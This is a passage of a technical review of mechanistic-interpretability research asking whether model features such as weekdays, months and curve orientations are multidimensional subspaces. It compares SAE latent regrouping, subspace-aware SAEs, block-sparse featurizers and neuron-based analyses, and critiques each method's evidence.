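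Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are an unusually favourable case for discrete states, and they leave continuous variables such as colour for future work. But even a discrete variable can have distances that the model uses. Character counts are whole numbers, but the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare the current count with the line width depend on the distance between the two. A list of ten latents, each labelled with a range of counts, would describe the values reasonably well but leave out the relation the heads use.

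## Can whole subspaces be found without labels?

DAS can isolate a variable only after a researcher has thought of it and labelled some examples. To find variables nobody has thought of, a method has to work from the activations alone. Researchers can either train an ordinary SAE and then work out which of its latents belong together, or train an autoencoder whose units are subspaces from the start.

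### Regrouping the latents of an SAE

Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, which misses any variable that an SAE covers with a few perpendicular latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active. For each token, they set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, ignoring how strong the activation is. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists originally used to describe magnets:

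p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. If the coupling is positive, the two tend to be active together and inactive together, and if it is negative, one tends to be active without the other. If it is zero, the two are independent once the state of every other latent is known. For example, latents for snow and Christmas might often be active together only because both go with December. A December latent would then explain this, and the coupling between snow and Christmas would be close to zero.

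The signs of the couplings indicate how an SAE has encoded a variable. Under capture, the same few latents are active for every value, so their couplings are positive. Under shattering, only one latent is active at a time, as when each weekday has its own, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs within a group to get a score between −1 and 1.

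The signature of capture doesn't quite fit ReLU SAEs. If four latents along u, −u, v and −v cover the weekday plane, the latents along u and −u are never active together, so their coupling is negative even though the code is compact.

Bhalla and colleagues find groups by running a standard community-detection algorithm on the absolute values of the couplings. They then keep groups whose activations vary mostly along a few principal components. On their synthetic manifolds, the groups matched the true ones well enough to rebuild every type of shape.

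Real text is harder, partly because mutual exclusion is difficult to detect between rare latents. If the Monday and Tuesday latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they would coincide by chance only about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of exclusion. A general latent for day names would help, because the model could then capture that the two exclude each other even on tokens where either is likely.

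Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures: decoder similarity, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation between activation strengths, and pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents are active together than chance predicts). They used labels to pick three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, then checked whether each measure grouped the nine latents by variable. Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the three variables most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

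A simple conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model, and nine latents are too few to show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity. The comparison may also be unfair to decoder similarity, because the researchers may have picked the latents with the same procedure as for restricted R², which favours latents that point in different directions.

They then applied the whole procedure to one of their Llama 3.1 8B SAEs, which has 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This last group is the best evidence for the method's value, because nobody would have thought to label it.

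Still, Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one variable, which blurs the couplings, and the groups can only be as good as the latents they are made from. Bhalla and colleagues report that real SAEs show dilution, and under dilution the couplings form no clear communities. The couplings also can't fully separate latents that share a variable from latents for different things that occur together. For example, a direct link between December and Christmas would remain after correcting for other latents.

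### Making the subspace the unit

Dalili and Mahdavi avoid the need for regrouping with their subspace-aware SAE. It divides its latents into blocks of r, and each block is either active or inactive as a whole. For an activation x, block k computes a code pₖ = Eₖx with r coordinates. The autoencoder keeps the s blocks with the longest codes, sets the others to zero and adds up the results:

x̂ = Σ Dₖpₖ, summed over the s blocks kept

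The columns of Dₖ are the block's r decoder directions. There is no ReLU, so coordinates can be negative and a plane needs two directions instead of four.

Suppose one block holds the weekday plane. The length of its code gives the intensity of the feature, and the direction gives the day. Monday's code is (1, 0) and Tuesday's is (0.62, 0.78), and both have length 1. Selection depends only on length, so it treats all seven days alike. An L1 penalty would be 1 for Monday but 1.40 for Tuesday.

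A block may have more dimensions than its feature needs, so the loss includes a penalty on each block's nuclear norm:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖_*

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much it scales vectors along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a block with six dimensions rebuilds only the weekday plane, two singular values are 1 and the rest are 0, so the norm is 2. If it passes all six dimensions through unchanged, the norm is 6.

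The penalty works only partly. In a synthetic test with ten-dimensional blocks, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks that held one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, and barely changed the effective dimension of blocks that held eight-dimensional features.

The same penalty discourages splitting. If two blocks each handled half of a circle, each half would still vary in both dimensions, so each block would need two singular values and the total penalty would roughly double. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a related result for points spread evenly over a sphere. They assume that a block has enough dimensions, that only one block may be active at a time, and that λ is not too large. Under these conditions, at every global minimum of the loss, almost all the points go to a single block that spans the feature's subspace.

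The proof covers only a single feature on its own. When an activation contains several features, the encoder also has to select the right blocks, and Dalili and Mahdavi do not resolve that case. The theorem also concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

### Gains and losses in GPT-2

For their main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 300 million tokens. All of them had 24,576 decoder directions and a target of 120 active coordinates per token. The subspace-aware SAE arranged its directions in 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 active at a time. The table compares it with the best of three ordinary SAEs on each measure:

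| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Mean first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% (TopK) |
| Reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

Member prediction is the test described earlier, in which a classifier predicts, for example, which weekday a token names. Here the classifier uses either one block or up to six latents. The block's advantage is real but depends on how many directions the classifier can use. With up to 24 decoder directions, the scores rise to 94.8 and 86.7 percent, and the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. The test also leaves out latents specific to one member, which are the ones a shattering SAE would use to identify the day.

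Mean absorption measures how much of a concept's representation comes from latents or blocks other than the main ones for that concept. The test on the ten concept families compares whole blocks with single latents, which favors blocks because they are larger. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores every coordinate separately. Blocks still did better on that test, but not at every setting. With 60 active coordinates instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption, at 9.1 percent against 10.7 for the blocks.

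The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations. The original activations score 100 percent, and setting them to zero scores 0. A drop from 99.7 to 98.7 percent makes the shortfall from a perfect score about four times as large. One reason for the drop is that selecting whole blocks allows far fewer combinations than selecting individual latents. It takes about 1,089 bits to specify which 120 of 24,576 latents are active, but only 179 bits to specify which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active.

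Each block gets one automatic description, which is tested against the length of the block's code. This works poorly when a block responds to several related things. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six-dimensional space. A person might describe it well enough as "dates", but the block doesn't isolate the weekday as a variable, so someone would still have to notice the regions and separate them.

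### Removing months and weekdays from Mistral 7B

In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared the subspace-aware SAE with the ordinary SAE in which they had found 77 latents for months. By the same criteria, eight of the subspace-aware SAE's blocks responded to months. Two of them accounted for 67 percent of the eight blocks' total activity on month names, compared with 28 percent for the ordinary SAE's top 12 latents. Within the main block, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. The comparison between the two SAEs is less controlled than the one in GPT-2 because the ordinary SAE had twice as many decoder directions and far more of them active at once.

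The researchers also tested whether Mistral uses these blocks. They gave it prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". In layer 8, they took the activation at the first "Monday" and removed the part that lay in the eight-dimensional subspace of the block that best detected weekdays. They then added up the probabilities of all seven day names as the next token. They did the same for months.

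| What they removed | Probability of a month | Probability of a weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| The selected block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| The next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| The block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 86.1% | 90.0% |

The effect is large and specific to the selected block. But the experiment measures the total probability of all the day names, so it can't show whether the block determines which day the model predicts. Removing only the component that all seven days share might have a similar effect. The same limitation applies to a second experiment, which added a block's average contribution at the position of an unrelated noun. This raised the probability of a month from 5.6 to 34.6 percent and of a weekday from 5.0 to 52.0 percent. Adding twice the contribution raised them to 78.7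 and 80.1 percent. A stronger test would rotate the code within the block and check whether the model's prediction changes from Monday to Tuesday.

### Block-sparse featurizers

The idea of activating whole groups of coordinates is older than SAEs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, connect it to a long line of work in statistics and derive it from an assumption about activations. Suppose that each block is usually off and that, when it is on, its code is equally likely to lie anywhere inside a ball. With normally distributed noise, the most probable code for an activation x is then the one that minimises

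½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active and ignores where each code lies inside its block. Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so the researchers propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The vanilla version has a separate encoder and decoder and keeps the k blocks with the longest codes. It is much like the subspace-aware SAE without the nuclear-norm penalty.
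- The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions to encode and decode, with one learned number to correct the overall scale.
- The group-lasso version has no fixed limit. It shortens every code by a threshold θ, sets codes shorter than θ to zero, and penalises the total length of the codes.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues tested the three versions on sums of points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted when it was present, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions had an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though they report that it could use as many of its best directions as a block contains. The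 data were built to satisfy the assumption behind the blocks, so the test only checks that the method works when that assumption holds.

The test also included two mixture methods. MFA (a mixture of factor analysers) treats each activation as coming from one of many subspaces, with probabilities that add up to one. This works badly when an activation is a sum, as when a token is a weekday in a French legal text and the day, the language and the topic are all present at once. MFA scored 0.38, but 0.88 when Fel and colleagues added its subspaces' contributions instead of averaging them. The other method, SMixAE, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative coordinates and selected its units by length.

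Bilinear autoencoders, described in a 2025 paper by Dooms and Gauderis, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation instead of linear ones. A quadratic function such as (u·x)² + (v·x)² equals 1 for every day in the idealised week, so it can detect the whole circle, but the position on the circle has to come from something else.

### Curve detectors in an image model

The clearest example of a block that puts a split variable back together comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Some of its neurons each respond to curves in a different range of orientations, as in Olah and Batson's example, with gaps between the ranges. Later work trained SAEs on the model and found latents that fill most of the gaps, but each latent, like each neuron, responds to only a narrow range of angles.

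Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active for curves of every orientation. They gave the block 16 dimensions and measured its code as they rotated a synthetic curve through 360 degrees. The code traces a closed loop, which they split into waves the same way as the earlier calendar circles. The once-around wave accounts for 59 percent of the variance, the twice-around wave for 18 percent and the three-times-around wave for 12 percent. Each wave needs two dimensions, so these three need six.

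The twice-around wave has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which would explain an older observation that some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations. A list of latents, each labelled with a range of angles, would not have suggested this explanation.

Fel and colleagues call the many SAE latents an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. That seems right for the SAE latents, but the neurons are part of the network, and they divide the orientations too. The block shows that one subspace contains all the orientations, but not whether later layers use the subspace as a whole or read one range of angles at a time.

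### Blocks can split features and merge them

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. Each activation was the sum of four features. In one dataset the features occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The researchers also grouped the latents of an ordinary SAE after training, in two ways. These are the average R² scores for each feature:

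| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of the difference when features are independent, but less when they are correlated. Partial correlation, like an Ising coupling, corrects for indirect links, which may be why it holds up better than the alternative.

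The blocks' score of 0.77 is far from perfect, even though the number of active blocks and their size were matched to the data. Some features were split between blocks, nearly always two. Which features split varied between training runs, and every feature fit into one block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the total number of blocks didn't help. Allowing more blocks to be active made the results worse, and with eight active instead of four, every feature split.

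The two blocks end up nearly perpendicular, so each holds different dimensions of the feature, whereas the pieces of a shattered variable cover different values. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks first moved towards the feature at about the same time, then drifted apart. The researchers suspect that each block then learns mostly from the examples on which the other is inactive, but say they don't fully understand the process.

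Dalili and Mahdavi report that the subspaces of their most active GPT-2 blocks overlap little, with a median largest cosine similarity of 0.13 between pairs. This rules out the possibility that many of the blocks are near-copies of each other, but a feature split between perpendicular blocks would also produce low overlap.

To fix this, Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest. If a block's subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block already accepted, the rule skips it and records a win for the accepted block. Because only one of the two can be active at a time, each has to learn to rebuild the whole feature, and their subspaces become more alike. Once the overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the rule always skips the block with fewer wins when both could be selected.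 On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent.

One block can also absorb several unrelated features, which is the opposite failure. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw up to three straight-line features share a three-dimensional block. Sharing uses fewer blocks, and the loss depends only on how many are active. Such a block is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, so their two indices could help distinguish it from a block that holds a truly multidimensional feature.

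Smaller blocks would leave less room for sharing but couldn't hold larger features, and researchers have to choose the size before training. In GPT-2, with 12,288 decoder directions and 30 active coordinates, Dalili and Mahdavi found that no single size was best for both family absorption and first-letter absorption. Blocks of six dimensions had less family absorption than blocks of two (7.9 against 19.3 percent) but more first-letter absorption (14.9 against 7.7 percent).

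Jerpelea and Ananthram tried combining blocks of one, two and three dimensions under four selection rules, and all four failed. Under the simplest rule, the largest blocks tended to have the longest codes and also learned the one-dimensional features. A correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but features stayed in whichever block first learned them. The nuclear-norm penalty removes the need for several block sizes, but in the synthetic test it left blocks for one-dimensional features with about four dimensions.

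Splitting also occurs in real vision models. Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most features were divided among several blocks, and that they had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

### A comparison in robot models

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, from October 2026, makes the most direct comparison of blocks and latents so far. It studies models that turn camera images, an instruction and the robot's state into movements. Its SAEs are block-sparse featurizers with a block size of one, trained on the same 52 million activations as the featurizers with larger blocks, so the comparison isolates the effect of block size.

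A single three-dimensional block generally predicted the robot's state and progress better than a single latent did, and removing a block changed the planned movement more. Block size partly explains both results, because a block gives the predictor three numbers instead of one, and removing it takes away three dimensions.

The steering experiments are more informative. The researchers told the robot to pick up one of two objects, then changed a small set of blocks or latents to make it reach for the other. They first found the complete effect by swapping whole activations, and measured what share of it the smaller change reproduced in new scenes:

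| Where they intervened | Blocks changed | Share of the effect | Latents changed | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token from which the model plans its movement | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the block interventions on nouns and images as more compact than those on latents. That is true if each block counts as one unit, but 20.4 blocks contain about 61 coordinates, compared with 36 for the latents. The latents also transferred better to new scenes. Blocks add little where a single latent is enough, as at the planning token.

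Blocks did better than latents when the robot carried out the whole task. When the noun was changed inside the model, the robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials using blocks and 45 of 60 using latents. This is good evidence that blocks can be useful for control. It doesn't show that the gain comes from keeping a shape whole, because an object's identity is not obviously a curved variable like the weekday.

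It is also unclear how far the results from images and robots apply to text. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, where representations may depend more on how a text unfolds over time. The GPT-2 results suggest that blocks can still improve on single latents for text, but nobody has yet run the interventions on the weekday circle using a block found without labels.

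## How common are multidimensional encodings?

Weekdays, months, hours, years, character counts and numbers all seem to need more than one dimension, but this list is biased because researchers nearly always picked a variable that they already knew to be cyclic or ordered, then looked for its shape. Later additions were chosen in the same way. For example, *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models*, a set of online notes, cites the names of colours, which Modell and colleagues added. These examples can't show how common multidimensional encodings are, because nobody has a list of all the variables that a language model represents.

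Any method for listing a model's encodings must first assume what counts as one unit. Each SAE latent is one-dimensional by construction, so counting latents would show that none of the units are multidimensional. A featurizer with three-dimensional blocks can find units of one to three dimensions.

The percentage also depends on what is counted. Suppose a model tracks 10,000 variables, of which 100 need six dimensions each and the rest need one. Then 1 percent of the variables are multidimensional, but they account for 5.7 percent of the dimensions. If one of those 100 variables is always active, as the character count is in fixed-width text, every activation contains a multidimensional variable.

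### Three circles in a thousand clusters

The low count comes from Engels and colleagues, who clustered SAE latents by decoder direction. They inspected about 500 of their 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by eye and found three clear circles, for days, months and years. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found only the circles for days and months. That is 0.6 percent of the inspected clusters in GPT-2 and 0.1 percent in Mistral.

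These are percentages of clusters, not variables. In GPT-2, the algorithm had to divide 25,000 latents into exactly 1,000 clusters, whether or not the latents in a cluster were related.

The figure of three also includes only the variables that people recognised. Days (9th), years (15th) and months (28th) were among the top 28 clusters in the irreducibility ranking described earlier, and nobody has identified the other 25 as multidimensional variables. In a second ranking, based on each cluster's position in separate lists for the two indices, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th, behind days, years and 102 other clusters. Neither index has a natural cut-off, so the scores are compatible with three multidimensional variables or with more than a hundred.

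Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable examples, and suggest four explanations:

1. Some of the high-scoring clusters are multidimensional, but the researchers failed to interpret them.
2. Most multidimensional features need more than two dimensions.
3. The clustering isn't powerful enough to find some of them.
4. There really aren't many.

There is some evidence that people missed a few multidimensional encodings. In two of the top-ranked clusters, one for the word "such" and one for "B", the points partly group by the token that comes next. Engels and colleagues suggest that this might fit an earlier result from toy transformers, whose activations were arranged according to the model's estimates of what generates the text. Someone looking for a familiar variable like the month would not recognise this arrangement. The measurement-error group that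 Bhalla and colleagues found is a similar case.

The restriction to two dimensions probably mattered too. The automatic test scored four two-dimensional projections of each cluster (the first and second principal components, the second and third, and so on) and averaged the scores, so a circle that appears in only one projection gets a lower average. The test also never scores a curve through six dimensions, like the one for character counts, as a whole.

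The case against the clustering is stronger. Engels and colleagues varied the similarity cut-off in Mistral and recovered the weekday cluster only in a middle range. Lower cut-offs merged all the latents into one cluster, and higher ones left each latent on its own. A single cut-off is unlikely to suit every variable. They suggested also using how often latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues later grouped latents in roughly this way and found several variables.

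That search used a different model and different SAEs, so it can't show what the original search missed in GPT-2. It also produced examples, as did the blocks that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 and Mistral, but no later search appears to have scored every group in a language model for irreducibility and reported how many passed.

Work on the known examples gives some support to the last explanation, that there really are few multidimensional variables. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring, and Prieto and colleagues showed that a circle of months can arise from twelve on/off features. If a variable counts only when the positions between its values mean something, the weekdays may not qualify. They still qualify under the original statistical definition, which makes three only a lower bound on the number of multidimensional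 variables in GPT-2's layer 7.

### About three dimensions per concept in a vision model

The high count comes from block-sparse featurizers, whose units are small subspaces. Fel and colleagues trained them on the final layer of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and asked how many of its own dimensions each block uses. Their main measure was the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's codes divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most.

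Points spread evenly around a circle of radius one have a variance of 0.5 along each axis, so their stable rank is 1/0.5 = 2. A cloud with variances of 4 and 1 scores 5/4 = 1.25, because it is mostly a line. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives weak directions more credit. (It is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, after dividing them by their total.) The two can differ a lot:

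| Codes in the block | Variances | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A uniform circle | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| An elongated cloud | 4, 1 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| Three unrelated lines at right angles | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Seven weekdays, each with its own direction | Six equal | 6 | 6 |
| One strong direction and fifteen weak ones | 15, then fifteen of 2 | 3 | 11.5 |

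In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions to use. In their post about the work, Fel and colleagues give the average over 32,000 concepts as between two and four, and conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. (The 32,000 and the 16 probably come from different featurizers, since none in the paper's main sweep had more than 8,192 blocks of that size.)

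A stable rank of three means that the strongest direction holds a third of the variance, but the rest can be spread over more than two other directions. By effective rank, the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers used about 10 of the 16 dimensions, while the group-lasso version used about 3. So the estimate of a concept's dimension depends on the measure and, for effective rank, on the featurizer. The weak directions could be real detail about the concept or parts of other concepts that happen to lower the error.

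Stable rank also doesn't test whether a feature is irreducible. In the table, three unrelated lines score 3 and seven separate weekdays score 6, though both are reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition. Stable rank can also be lower than the number of dimensions a feature needs. In the cone described earlier, all weekdays share a component that grows with intensity. If that component is three times the radius of the circle and intensity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the stable rank is only 1.44, although the feature needs three dimensions.

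### Would a block fill up anyway?

Fel and colleagues point out that a block need not use all its dimensions, and that stable rank grows far more slowly than block size. This is a fair argument against the idea that blocks simply use every dimension available. But in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, there is no penalty for using an extra dimension once a block is active. Training will therefore use the dimension if it lowers the reconstruction error at all, and in their experiments reconstruction did improve steadily as block size increased.

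The synthetic tests described earlier show that this can inflate the numbers. Without a nuclear-norm penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi's ten-dimensional blocks used about seven dimensions for a one-dimensional feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that each contained three straight lines. These blocks could score as high as 3, the same as the average concept in DINOv3. The lines shared a block even though there were 256 blocks for 128 features.

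Jerpelea and Ananthram found more sharing when they trained a block version of a crosscoder that represented two models with one shared set of codes. Their synthetic data had 64 features common to both models and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to the first model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the second. A block can represent both because each model's decoder can use different coordinates, whereas a single latent could do so only if the two features always had the same strength.

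One way to penalize extra dimensions is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Fel and colleagues added up the bits for the list of active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and the dictionary. Larger blocks leave less error but have longer codes. With a permitted error of 20 percent, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version needed the fewest with blocks of one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

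This comparison favours blocks over single directions more often than not, but it doesn't show that a block holds one variable. Much of the saving in bits comes from naming a few blocks instead of many latents. Grouping any latents that are usually active together would save bits in the same way, whether they encode one variable or two that often occur together.

A better control would be to train the same featurizers on synthetic activations in which every feature is a straight line, matching the number of active features, their frequencies and their correlations to DINOv3 as closely as possible. If the average stable rank were still near three, the DINOv3 figure would mostly reflect the method, while a value near one would make the case for multidimensional concepts much stronger. Running the separability and mixture tests on each block would then help distinguish real multidimensional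 features from several lines sharing a block.

There seems to be no comparable figure for a model trained only on text. The nearest is from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, which reports a mean stable rank of about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in MolmoAct2. That model reads instructions, but it also processes camera images and the robot's own position, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for language. Fel and colleagues write of their own estimate, "We would not call this a final answer". They suggest that visual concepts have a few dimensions because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. There is no such obvious reason for concepts in text to have two to four dimensions.

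### Neurons with one main job

Several recent papers seem to suggest the opposite, because they find that single neurons (hidden units of an MLP layer) are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data.

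Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in language models have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, sorts neurons by whether they have one mode of use, mostly one, or several. One example is a neuron that is mostly about Colorado but occasionally about tornadoes.

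Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, two contexts that seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

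None of this conflicts with multidimensional variables, because these papers are about how many concepts each neuron responds to, while the dimension of a variable depends on how its values are arranged. Suppose an MLP layer reads the idealised weekday plane with seven neurons that work like the one-per-day latents described earlier. Each neuron responds to only one day, but the days still lie in a plane. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a real example of this.

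Another example is the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which write to circles for the sum. A catalogue of neurons could list them as 28 one-dimensional units and describe each correctly, for example as a detector of odd sums, but a catalogue of subspaces would list a handful of circles.

Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are also consistent with this. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning even when the information is spread over many neurons.

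The disagreement is over which description is more basic. Fel and colleagues say that neurons and SAE latents both give a fractured view of a single curve manifold, while Cammarata, a co-author of both papers, treats the neurons as the network's own units. One good reason to start with neurons is that an MLP applies its non-linear step to each one separately, whereas the residual stream has no preferred axes. But a list of neurons, like a list of latents, leaves out the distances between the variable's values.

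The number of neurons in use also doesn't show how common multidimensional encodings are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their prediction loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models might divide each variable among more neurons or track more variables at once, and a count of neurons can't distinguish the two.
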